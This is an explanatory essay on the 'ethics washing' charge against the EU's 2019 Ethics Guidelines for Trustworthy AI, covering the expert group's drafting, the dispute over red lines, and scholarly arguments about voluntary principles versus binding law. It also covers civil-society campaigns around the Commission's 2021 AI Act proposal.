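# Ethics-washing arguments and the EU's move from voluntary AI guidelines to the AI Act

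## What was called ethics washing in the EU's 2019 AI guidelines?

Ethics washing means using ethics talk, boards or codes to look responsible while avoiding or delaying binding rules. The term follows "greenwashing", companies' empty claims to protect the environment. It was in use by 2018, when Wagner wrote about it in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied it to the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which he and other experts had written for the European Commission.

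The charge of ethics washing depends on the difference between soft law and hard law. Soft law is guidance that people can ignore without punishment, such as a code of conduct or a checklist. Hard law is binding, and authorities or courts can enforce it. An EU regulation is hard law that applies directly in every member state.

Making an EU regulation usually takes years. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then work out their amendments. The three institutions negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council adopt it. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, follows the EU's AI law through this process from the Commission's 2021 proposal. The group's *Big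 Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) says that the Commission and the standard-setting bodies settle much of the detail after the law is agreed. In April 2019 the Commission had not yet proposed an AI law, so anyone who wanted to delay one could still try to do so at every stage.

### The guidelines

In April 2018, the Commission published a strategy for AI that called for more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable "ethical and legal framework". That June it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG), with 52 members. The lawyer Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission and later described its work in her own name. Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group had to write two reports. The first, the Ethics Guidelines, was for people who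 build or use AI systems. The second, a set of policy and investment recommendations due a few months later, was for the EU institutions and national governments. The group was to give its advice on new law in this second report.

The members published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. It moves from the abstract to the practical. At the top stand four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people should be able to understand how a system works and reaches its decisions. From these the group derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) web page explains roughly as follows:

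- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system;
- technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong;
- privacy and data governance: the data are sound, and only those with a legitimate reason have access to them;
- transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with a machine;
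- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone;
- societal and environmental well-being: the system does not harm society, future generations or other living beings;
- accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can get redress.

The last part is an assessment list that turns each requirement into questions for developers. Companies and other organisations tested it from June to December 2019, and the group issued a revised version as a self-assessment checklist in July 2020.

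The guidelines were voluntary, so a company that ignored them faced no legal consequence, and the group had no power to create one. Its members wrote in both the draft and the final version that they did not intend the text to replace or deter regulation.

Some people who commented on the draft thought it blurred ethics and law, and a few took it for ethics washing. In response, Smuha recounts, the group appointed a small legal task force to go through the text. The draft had described trustworthy AI as having two components, an "ethical purpose" (which included obeying the law) and technical robustness. The final version has three components, requiring AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. The group developed only the ethical and robust parts. It assumed that developers would comply with existing law and did not spell out what that law required. The new wording made it harder to mistake the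 guidelines for a substitute for law, but the group did not address where the law fell short until its later recommendations.

### Who sat in the group

The most detailed account of the drafting is *No red lines*, a German article by the journalists Klöver and Fanta that the watchdog AlgorithmWatch republished in English. By their count, 23 of the 52 experts came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and lobby associations brought industry's total to 26. They counted four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Metzinger's slides from March 2019, on the European Parliament's website, list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Those figures add up to 52, so he must have counted the lobby associations under academia or civil society.

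By Klöver and Fanta's count, business held 26 of the group's 52 seats, exactly half, although the digital-rights organisation Access Now spoke of a business majority. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, herself a member, complained that the software company SAP was in effect present three times: through its own AI expert, through the lobby association DigitalEurope, and through the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

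How much the numbers mattered depends on how the group made decisions. Its rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Smuha argues that no set of members could therefore impose its views on the others. This fairly answers the complaint about a majority. But consensus makes it easier to block a text, such as an outright prohibition, than to pass one.

### The red lines

A red line is a use of AI that is ruled out altogether and not weighed against its benefits. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had originally asked him and Urs Bergmann to define such limits. Bergmann developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, so one of the two drafters came from industry. They held several workshops and arrived at a list that included:

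- research on autonomous weapons;
- the scoring of citizens, as in China;
- the automated identification of individuals by facial recognition;
- AI systems that operate in disguise, so that people do not know they are dealing with a machine.

An early version of the guidelines still used the strong wording. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by Freshfields, a law firm that took part in the group's workshops, describes a leaked draft. The draft's section on "Red Lines for the application of AI" listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory".

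When the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), that section had become "Critical concerns raised by AI". The members wrote that they "did not reach agreement" on how far the listed uses raised concerns, and they asked the public for its opinion. All four subjects were still present, mostly with conditions attached. On identification, the group asked for proportionate use and better forms of consent, and noted that identifying people is sometimes desirable, for example to detect fraud. It saw a danger in large-scale scoring of citizens' moral character by public authorities, "especially when" the scoring was disproportionate or had no legitimate purpose. For narrower kinds of scoring, it wanted transparency and ideally an opt-out. It backed the European Parliament's call for a binding position on autonomous weapons,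 but added that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. The demand on disguised systems, that a person must always know whether the other party is a human being or a machine, was the only one close to absolute.

Klöver and Fanta report that the final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It refers instead to "concerns" and "tensions", which developers should weigh and document. Metzinger said that numerous industry representatives had pushed for the removal. Pachl named one of them, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of DigitalEurope, whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists.

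The account of who removed the words therefore comes from two insiders, both of whom wanted binding rules. The drafts confirm that the wording was softened and that the members disagreed, but not who pressed for the change.

Members from outside industry also pushed for cuts. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness and systems that escape human control. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if those concerns stayed in. Only a footnote remained. This fits Smuha's recollection that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. Her examples are artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a human can) and the principle of beneficence, or doing good, but she does not discuss the red lines.

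The final text still states that some fundamental rights, including human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged the point about trade-offs in his slides, directly under his complaint that no non-negotiable red lines remained. But the final text dropped the list of named uses that were forbidden. That left a general rule in a voluntary document, under which the developer decides whether its own product has crossed the limit.

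### Metzinger's charge

Metzinger criticized the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as they came out. In the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also thought its central idea of trustworthy AI was "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy and a dishonest company with reliable AI will do more harm. In his opinion, the talk of trustworthy AI was about developing future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy. This criticism applies to the Commission as well as the companies.

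Metzinger's harshest criticism was of industry's motives. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) quotes him as writing that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time", to distract the public and to prevent or delay effective regulation. Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final guidelines, agreed.

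Yet in the same article Metzinger called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject". He wrote that the United States and China had nothing comparable, and he thought the grounding in European fundamental values was excellent. He complained that the group had destroyed the real substance in the parts that should have covered long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

The claim about motives is harder to establish than the claim about the text. Lobbyists wanted weaker guidelines, but this does not prove that they wanted guidelines in order to hold off a law. Klöver and Fanta come closer to providing evidence of delay. In November 2018 the group paused its discussion of legislation because it feared the guidelines would not be ready in time, and they observed that this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the deadline alone could explain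 the pause. The group had nine months to write the guidelines alongside a second report, and its own members criticised the timetable.

Metzinger also had an institutional interest. He represented the European University Association in the group, and his slides propose spending 12.5 percent of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network across the universities. Times Higher Education reported that he repeated the charge to university leaders that April and extended it to Facebook's $7.5 million gift for an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich. Christoph Lütge, the head of the centre, answered that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", even if one questions a company's motives. Lütge was defending his centre, not the EU guidelines, but his answer shows that the dispute is over whether to judge by outcome or purpose. Metzinger defined ethics washing by its purpose,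 so a good outcome would not disprove it.

Other critics shared some of his objections. Molavi (2019), in a law journal, questioned the group's diversity and argued for effective red lines. A year later, Metzinger and a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* for Tagesspiegel Background. By then the Commission had published a White Paper on AI without direct input from the group, and the two concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

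### The replies

Neither the Commission nor the industry members appear to have answered Metzinger's account of the red lines in their own names. Smuha gives the fullest defence of the guidelines. She points out that every member signed the document and that none used the right to add a dissenting opinion. Metzinger therefore signed too, although a note on the first page said that members might not agree with every statement. She also considers it misplaced to blame the group for writing something non-binding, because that was its mandate. This clears the experts but does not explain why the Commission began with ethics. Smuha responds that many EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission was reviewing several of them with AI in mind, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones.

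Her best evidence is the group's other report, published on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the guidelines. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed about the red lines, were jointly responsible for drafting it. In it, the group called on the EU to explore binding regulation of the "critical concerns" and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and prior oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

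## Do the ethics-washing arguments show that law was needed?

Critics have given three arguments that voluntary guidelines like the EU's were not enough, and they often fail to distinguish them. The substitution argument is that companies offer ethics in order to avoid regulation. The enforcement argument is that principles without penalties change little. The argument from misconceived ethics is that AI ethics imitates law and so neglects what ethics does best. Only the enforcement argument supports hard law fairly directly, and it does so only if nobody except the state can impose the penalties.

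### Substitution

Wagner observed in 2018 that policy makers agreed that something must be done about technology, but not on what to do. Ethics looked like the easy option for governments that were unable or unwilling to regulate. He argued that companies and governments use ethical commitments in place of rules, and that these commitments give people less than rules would because nobody can go to court over them. It follows that a government should not accept ethics as a reason to postpone legislation.

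His best-known example is Google's AI company DeepMind. At a conference panel, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. DeepMind was at the centre of a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, which it had obtained without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for that. The episode shows that talk of ethics can draw attention away from a breach of law. But data protection law already applied, so the example supports enforcing that law and does not show that a rule was missing.

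Wagner's criticism of the Commission comes closer to showing a gap. The Commission had announced that its ethics guidelines would build on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technology. In voluntary guidelines they became "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could claim. The Commission threatened stricter rules but did not specify what they would contain or what would trigger them. Wagner concluded that companies would have to violate the rights often and publicly before the Commission acted, so anyone who wanted binding rules had a perverse reason to hope for violations. This part of his chapter bears most directly on the need for new law, because the Charter is addressed mainly to EU institutions and member states, and legislation is usually needed to apply its rights to private developers.

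Wagner did not reject ethics. He distinguished "thin" from "thick" approaches and set six minimum conditions for a thick one:

1. early and regular participation by all relevant outsiders;
2. independent external oversight, though not necessarily by a public body;
3. transparent procedures that explain why decisions were taken;
4. a stable list of standards, with a plausible reason for choosing these values over others;
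5. no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights;
6. a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and of what happens when the two conflict.

The EU guidelines, which the expert group finished after he wrote, meet some of these conditions, such as public consultation and a basis in fundamental rights. But they include no outside oversight of a company's self-assessment, and the dispute over the red lines shows that outsiders could see little of the group's decision-making. Thick ethics also does not solve the problem of enforcement, because even a company that met all six conditions could break its promises without a legal penalty.

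Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley which found that speakers at ethics events routinely presented ethics as self-regulation needed "to stave off increased governmental regulation". Green also cites Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab and came to think that the discourse of ethical AI served the same purpose. This is good evidence of companies' motives, but it comes from the United States. For Europe, Green relies on Metzinger's newspaper article, as do many other academic critics, so the number of papers that repeat the charge against the EU guidelines is a poor measure of its independent support.

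Better evidence of companies' motives would still not show that a law was needed. Companies oppose bad regulation as well as good, and the need for a law depends on what AI systems do to people and whether existing law deals with it. Ethics guidelines could also have supplied some of a law's content, even if they delayed it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) acknowledges the suspicion that companies use principles to avoid costly regulation, but adds that these principles were playing "a fundamental role" in how EU and US regulation was developing.

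### Enforcement

The enforcement argument does not depend on anyone's motives. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, finds three faults in AI principles. They are meaningless, because a company can define words such as "fairness" to suit a product it has already planned. They are isolated, because the industry and the universities that train its engineers largely ignore ethics. They are also toothless, because breaking them has no consequences.

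Munn collects evidence for this. Hagendorff examined 22 sets of guidelines and found that they lacked enforcement mechanisms. In 2019, Google announced an external council to review its AI projects, but gave it no power to veto them. McNamara and colleagues told some software engineering students and professional developers to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference between this group's decisions and those of a control group. When Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies that were developing AI, all of them agreed that ethics was important but said that their development work did not take it into account.

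The experiment tests whether a code changes an individual's choices. A company's public promise is different because journalists and customers can hold the company to it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83.3 percent. On the security of model weights, the files that hold a trained model, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies disclosed, so a zero may reflect secrecy, and a high score does not prove that the promise caused the behaviour. The results are more consistent with voluntary commitments working unevenly than with their being useless. But uneven protection may be reason enough to want a binding rule for people whose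 safety depends on the lowest-scoring companies.

Munn's remedy goes well beyond legislation. He wants developers to consult the groups that AI harms most, and he favours detailed technical work such as documenting datasets and auditing systems at each stage of production. He says accountability needs enforcement through lawsuits, fines or bans, but he also gives insurers and professional societies a role. His argument shows that somebody must be able to impose consequences for violations, but not who that should be.

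In *Does the European AI Act bring ethics and law closer together*, the AI researcher Knott (2025) gives a reason why the state should be the enforcer. Knott argues that large AI companies profit from keeping users engaged, which is not the same as serving the public good. Users also find it hard to leave, because someone who quits a social media platform cannot take their followers along. Given the power of these companies, Knott concludes that action against their interests "can only happen through the law". With this premise, the enforcement argument supports hard law. It also gives the law an ethical purpose, and Knott calls the AI Act "a fundamentally ethical project".

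The obvious reply to Munn is that a lack of penalties is a reason to add them, not to give up on principles. His other two complaints also apply to legislation. If "fairness" is too vague to guide a company, a statute that demands fairness will be just as vague until regulators or courts say what it requires. An industry that ignores codes may also resist statutes. Munn describes how Uber and Airbnb expanded faster than legislators could respond, and how large technology companies fight regulation in court.

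Salomé Viljoen generalises this doubt in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue that Green edited. Viljoen argues that law is as contestable as ethics, and that existing law helped create the technology industry's ethical crises. Someone who shows that voluntary principles have failed still has to show which law would do better.

### A different idea of ethics

Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues made a different complaint in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* (2020). They argued that a "law conception of ethics" dominates the field, with AI ethicists treating ethics as a softer version of law and writing lists of principles for others to follow. This account of the article is second-hand, based on a summary by Segerdahl, who edits a research ethics blog, and on Rességuier and Rodrigues's later work.

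Law-like ethics invites misuse. Rességuier and Rodrigues (2021) explain in *Ethics as attention to context* that industry prefers principles because they leave room for manoeuvre, while legal rules may draw hard lines that restrict innovation. According to Segerdahl, however, their main objection was that law-like ethics does not help people think clearly about the new situations AI keeps producing, such as new uses of robots, new ways for governments and companies to monitor people, and new forms of dependence. They wanted an ethics that constantly renews people's ability to see what is new, in close collaboration with the social sciences.

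Munn cites the 2020 article to support his point that AI ethics lacks penalties, but "toothless" has a second meaning there. The "teeth of ethics" that its authors wanted to bring back were its powers of attention. They also warned against using ethics in place of regulation, but this supports hard law only indirectly. If ethics should not replace regulation, something else must regulate AI, and legislation is the natural candidate. Their call for a better ethics would still apply in a country that already had strict AI laws.

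Rességuier and Rodrigues explain what attention involves more fully in their 2021 article. They draw on the ethics of care, a feminist tradition that grew out of Carol Gilligan's work in the 1980s and starts from particular situations and relationships instead of general principles. Someone who builds a system on crime data, for example, should know about the historical injustices that shaped the data. White men are over-represented in health data, so a system trained on that data may lead to worse care for everyone else. Rességuier and Rodrigues offer this approach as a complement to principles. They also advise policy makers to protect whistle-blowers and to "require/encourage/mandate" assessments of AI's effects on society and human rights, wording that leaves open how much of this should be law.

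Rességuier (2023), in *The need for an interdisciplinary approach to AI research*, restated the argument as a distinction between norms and a continuing process of reflection. Reflection produces and changes norms, which in turn give it structure. Confusing the two weakens both. Companies can then easily manipulate the norms, which allows ethics washing, and people reflect too superficially to question who holds power. Rességuier placed the AI Act, then still under negotiation, among the norms, as an example of how to require compliance.

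The following year Rességuier (2024), in *Research Ethics Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using research ethics committees, which review projects before and sometimes during the research, to strengthen both. The committees could impose requirements, and a funder could withdraw its money from researchers who ignored those requirements, as the EU's Horizon Europe research programme can. Rességuier calls this "soft law", although losing a grant is a real penalty that the EU guidelines never carried. The committees could also keep reflection going by asking researchers for a statement of their project's effects on society, or by arranging talks with an outside expert at several stages.

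Rességuier and Ufert (2024), in *AI research ethics is in its infancy*, then tied this plan to the AI Act by suggesting that committees borrow its division of AI systems by risk and some of its obligations. In their plan, hard law strengthens ethics by giving committees standards they had lacked. The August 2023 draft did not apply those obligations to scientific research, but they still expected the Act to influence research strongly, because researchers must think ahead to selling a system or testing it in real conditions. After the Act was adopted, *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argued that the Act's research exceptions often do not fit how AI researchers work, so the obligations may apply to some of them directly.

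The problem with an ethics of attention is that it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. A company can hold workshops on the social context of its products as easily as it can publish principles, and outsiders would have even less to check it against. Rességuier later insisted on norms as well as reflection, which largely answers this objection, but does so by bringing back requirements and penalties.

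### Ethics alongside law

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies practise ethics washing but criticises "ethics bashing", which treats moral philosophy as if it were nothing more than the ethics boards and self-regulation schemes set up in its name. In Bietti's view, some critics mistake philosophy for a communications strategy, set it against political organising, or dismiss it as ivory-tower theory. Bietti sees ethics as a form of inquiry that helps people compare policies, of which self-regulation is only one. This is a fair correction to careless versions of the ethics-washing charge, because anyone who says that the law should forbid a use of AI is making an ethical judgement. Metzinger's demand for red lines, for example, was an ethical argument.

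Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, agrees that a company's use of ethics differs from ethics as such, but suspects that companies find ethics easy to abuse because ethicists concentrate on principles. Van Maanen recalls a US commission on medical and behavioural research in the 1970s whose members, from very different backgrounds, usually agreed about specific cases and disagreed only when they turned to principles. *Against the Conflation of Corporate Strategy, Ethics, and the Politics of AI* (2023), a reply to van Maanen, questions whether ethics is the problem. The answer matters more for how philosophers should work than for whether law was needed, because even good ethical discussion gives no remedy to a person harmed by an AI system.

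Wagner later put more weight on cooperation. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, still hold that the real purpose of many corporate ethics boards is to prevent or limit regulation. They also criticise the expert group's draft guidelines for reducing fundamental rights to slogans such as "do good" and "do no harm". But they reject the idea that ethics and law must compete for control, and call ethics the "critical best friend" of legal regulation. In their view, law can remove pressures that leave people few real choices, and ethics can question the constraints that law imposes.

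Their model is British medicine, where doctors, too, once invoked professional ethics to keep the law out. Under a test from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow doctors accepts the practice as proper. Critics thought this left too much to the profession, and the courts have since narrowed the test. The General Medical Council, which registers doctors, also changed its guidance. Until 1995 it mainly listed the misconduct for which doctors could lose their registration, and later guidance set out what good practice requires. Lay people also sit on the tribunals that review whether a psychiatric patient's prolonged detention is justified.

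Computing has nothing comparable. The ACM's code describes violations as inconsistent with membership, but leaves unclear whether the association will expel anyone. Delacroix and Wagner want professional bodies that can impose real sanctions and that listen to the communities their members affect. A 2019 bill in Quebec would have required a professional licence for some kinds of computing work. Microsoft and others lobbied against it, and Delacroix and Wagner agree that its scope was too wide. They would start with a small set of high-risk uses, such as software for election campaigns, and extend the list slowly.

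The comparison with medicine has limits. Most programmers do not need a licence that a professional body could revoke, and many work on products for people they will never meet. Delacroix and Wagner concede that only empirical research could show whether professionals and the public can develop standards together in this field. They want professional bodies to complement legislation, and write that their proposal "both presupposes and reinforces the call for robust top-down regulation". They also think that the Commission was the wrong organisation to convene an expert panel on AI ethics. In their view, professional bodies should have led that work, while public authorities took responsibility for fundamental rights and drew up the regulation to protect them.

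## How did the critique enter the campaign for binding rules, and did it move the Commission?

Campaigners took up the critique of voluntary ethics in a milder form than Metzinger's. In 2019, Access Now argued that ethics guidelines could not replace enforceable law. By 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network that includes Access Now, was leading the campaign. In its letters, EDRi argued from fundamental rights and did not mention ethics guidelines. The Commission had already decided to legislate by then, so the letters could affect what the law would forbid but could hardly affect whether there would be a law.

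### From ethics to human rights

Access Now had a seat in the expert group through its policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now's April 2019 response to the guidelines, Hidvegi and Daniel Leufer supported the group's aims but wrote that its work could "only be a first step". They saw two problems with any ethics guidelines: people disagree about ethical standards, and nobody has to follow the guidelines. They thought the group had handled the first problem well by basing its principles on fundamental rights. They wanted human rights to be enforced, and thought this basis would also make the principles easier to turn into law, because human rights law already has the standards and institutions that ethics lacks.

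These critics came closest to the charge of ethics washing when they warned that too much attention to ethics could distract from the goal of enforceable laws. They asked the Commission to make sure that Trustworthy AI was "not just an empty brand name" and complained that business had too much influence in the group. But they did not use the term or accuse companies of promoting ethics to delay regulation. They wanted red lines, enforceable human rights impact assessments, a survey of the laws that already applied to AI, and updates where those laws had gaps. They did not ask for a single AI law, which the Commission later chose.

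In October 2020 Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies and civil-society organisations, after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes. It wanted impact assessments and red lines "rather than an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach". (In a sandbox, companies test new products under a regulator's supervision.) It also called for an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance.

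Access Now's account is first-hand evidence that a voluntary forum had little effect on companies, though it comes from one member with a year's experience. Access Now also rejected a risk-based approach along with ethics, and a risk-based approach was what the Commission had proposed eight months earlier.

### How the Commission came to reject a voluntary scheme

The Commission set out its first ideas for a law in the White Paper of February 2020. According to the international lawyer Burri's *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, the White Paper recommended one law for all kinds of AI instead of separate rules for each sector, with stricter rules for riskier uses. An application would count as high-risk if it belonged to a sensitive field, such as health care, and posed a concrete risk.

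Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wrote in Tagesspiegel Background that the plan's strongest proposal was to assess AI systems before companies could sell them in Europe. But they feared that the division into high and low risk would become a "Trojan horse", because anything not clearly high-risk could enter the market unchecked. They also complained that ethics was now "completely absent", which Metzinger wanted alongside binding rules.

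The Commission received more than 1,200 responses to the White Paper and reported some of the results in its *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposed law. Among small and medium-sized companies, 16 percent thought current law was sufficient, 37 percent saw gaps in it, and 40 percent saw a need for new law. Most large companies also considered current law insufficient, and almost no civil-society organisation was satisfied with it. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures do not represent all companies. Even so, they do not fit the idea that industry as a whole opposed any change in the law.

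In July 2020 the Commission published a paper whose options ranged from doing nothing, through soft law and a voluntary label, to binding rules for some or all AI systems. CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, supported the soft-law option and agreed that it could "facilitate and spur industry-led intervention". Bitkom, a German association representing more than 2,700 digital companies, saw no need in principle for a specific AI law and wanted soft law as the basis.

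These replies support the substitution argument in Europe more directly than the dispute over the guidelines did, because here the Commission offered soft law as an alternative to binding rules and industry associations favoured it. But both associations also accepted some binding rules, CCIA for a narrowly defined set of high-risk uses and Bitkom in sectors where a review of existing law found gaps. They also stated their preference openly, whereas ethics washing involves a pretence.

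In 2021 the Commission rejected the voluntary options, including a label that was stricter than the Ethics Guidelines. Companies could choose whether to join the label scheme, but those that did would have to meet fixed requirements, and national authorities could penalise false claims. The Commission concluded that the label would protect safety and fundamental rights no better than the existing situation, because nothing guaranteed that most high-risk systems would carry it. Companies would also remain unsure how existing law applied to AI, and member states might pass their own laws, dividing the single market.

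The worry about systems without a label is essentially the enforcement argument, but the Commission made it without accusing anyone of bad faith. The Commission's concerns about legal certainty and the single market are unrelated to ethics washing.

The Commission still kept soft law for systems that were not high-risk. It planned voluntary codes of conduct that industry would write and the Commission would neither approve nor enforce. As a safeguard against empty promises, it suggested treating a false claim to follow a code as an unfair commercial practice.

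### The January letter and the 2021 proposal

On 12 January 2021, EDRi and more than 60 other organisations sent the Commission an open letter. EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021) based its demands on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. It named five areas in which the law should ban or restrict AI, with examples such as a tool for detecting lies in immigration applications and SyRI, a Dutch system for finding benefit fraud. It also argued that clear legal limits would give European companies certainty and fair competition.

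The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It divided AI systems into four tiers:

- **Prohibited practices.** These were manipulation by subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, both only where physical or psychological harm was likely; social scoring by public authorities; and some live remote biometric identification in public places, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.
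- **High-risk systems.** These included AI in products such as medical devices, and listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, policing, border control and the courts. They had to meet mandatory requirements.
- **Systems with transparency duties.** People had to be told, for example, that they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake, an image or recording that AI has fabricated or altered.
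- **All other systems.** These faced no new obligations, but their providers could follow a voluntary code.

Providers of high-risk systems would have to examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, give users enough information to interpret the system's output, and make human oversight possible. The system would have to be accurate, robust and secure, and the provider would have to manage its risks for as long as it was in use. Before selling it, the provider would carry out a conformity assessment, usually without an outside check. The main exceptions were remote biometric identification and AI in products that already needed outside approval. Providers would still mostly assess themselves, as with the expert group's checklist, but authorities could now inspect a system afterwards and penalise violations.

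The proposal met the demands of the January letter unevenly:

| Area | What EDRi asked for | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric mass surveillance | A ban on indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use in public | A ban on some live identification, with security exceptions; other remote identification high-risk |
| Borders and migration | A ban, or a moratorium until independent assessment | High-risk requirements for listed uses |
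| Social scoring and access to benefits | Legal restrictions | A ban on social scoring by public authorities; high-risk requirements for decisions on benefits |
| Predictive policing | A ban | High-risk requirements |
| Risk assessment in criminal justice | Legal limits | High-risk requirements |

The Commission went at least as far on social scoring as the letter had asked. EDRi had also demanded limits on AI in benefits and criminal justice, and the Commission's mandatory requirements are limits of a kind. The Commission most clearly refused the demands on predictive policing and borders, where it considered bans and decided against them. It also rejected a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, which EDRi and Access Now had wanted in some form, because it thought the assessments that data protection law already required were enough.

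The European Commission argued that a complete ban on remote biometric identification would prevent its use against an imminent terrorist threat. It also argued that the other systems could be beneficial with proper safeguards, for instance by helping authorities distribute scarce resources or by reducing the discrimination in human decisions. These are serious arguments for regulating these uses, but they depend on weighing benefits against harms, which a red line is meant to rule out.

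### Did the campaign change the proposal?

The Commission cited the January letter as a request for bans and again when it explained the ban on social scoring. It also wrote of "clear red lines", an expression that the expert group had removed from its guidelines. But in the same passage on social scoring, it noted that the expert group had recommended a similar ban in June 2019 and that Parliament had also requested one. The social scoring ban, the campaign's clearest success, therefore has at least two other possible sources, including the expert group that Metzinger had criticised.

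A leaked draft of the law, which EDRi's *Civil society calls for stronger protections for fundamental rights* (2021) dates to January 2021, already contained a list of prohibited practices. The Commission had therefore probably decided to include bans before the January letter could have had much effect.

The campaign more plausibly influenced the rules on biometric identification. In a letter to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, EDRi (2021) and 14 of its members complained that the leaked draft allowed biometric mass surveillance under conditions that member states could easily meet. The published proposal prohibited some live identification outright. The letter, dated 20 April, the day before publication, came too late to cause the change, but the Commission had already been under pressure for weeks. In March, EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021) reported that 116 members of the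 European Parliament (MEPs) had written to the Commission in support of the January letter. Around 1 April, 56 groups called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance "without exceptions", in a letter published by Statewatch (2021).

The timing is consistent with campaigners having influenced the Commission, but others had also asked for limits. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had proposed restrictions on facial recognition that January. In the White Paper consultation, 28 percent of respondents had supported a general ban on remote biometric identification in public places.

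Von der Leyen's 29 March letter to MEPs shows that the subject had reached the Commission's president. According to EDRi, she promised mandatory rules for all high-risk AI and stronger measures for uses incompatible with fundamental rights. Digital Watch's *MEPs call on the European Commission to prioritise human rights* describes an open letter in which MEPs had asked for the possibility of bans and for mandatory rules beyond high-risk uses. Her promise matched only the first request. Since the leaked draft already included bans, she may simply have been describing the Commission's plans.

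Her later replies show that the Commission did not go as far as the campaigners wanted. On 10 May, von der Leyen (2021) told MEPs that the leaked draft had not been the Commission's final position, and called the "unconditional" use of remote biometric identification particularly intrusive. The campaigners also objected to conditional use. In a reply published by the MEP Rasmus Andresen (2021), she wrote that emotion recognition systems would have transparency duties and would count as high-risk in listed uses, such as employment and border control.

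### Did the critique lead the Commission to legislate?

There is weaker evidence that the critique influenced the decision to legislate at all. The European Commission wrote that the European Council, where the heads of government meet, had given it the task, that Parliament had requested the law, and that the consultation supported it. In February 2017, before the expert group existed and before Wagner published his critique, Parliament had urged the Commission to legislate on AI and robotics where necessary. The Commission also praised the expert group's composition as "inclusive and broad", which contradicted Access Now's complaint.

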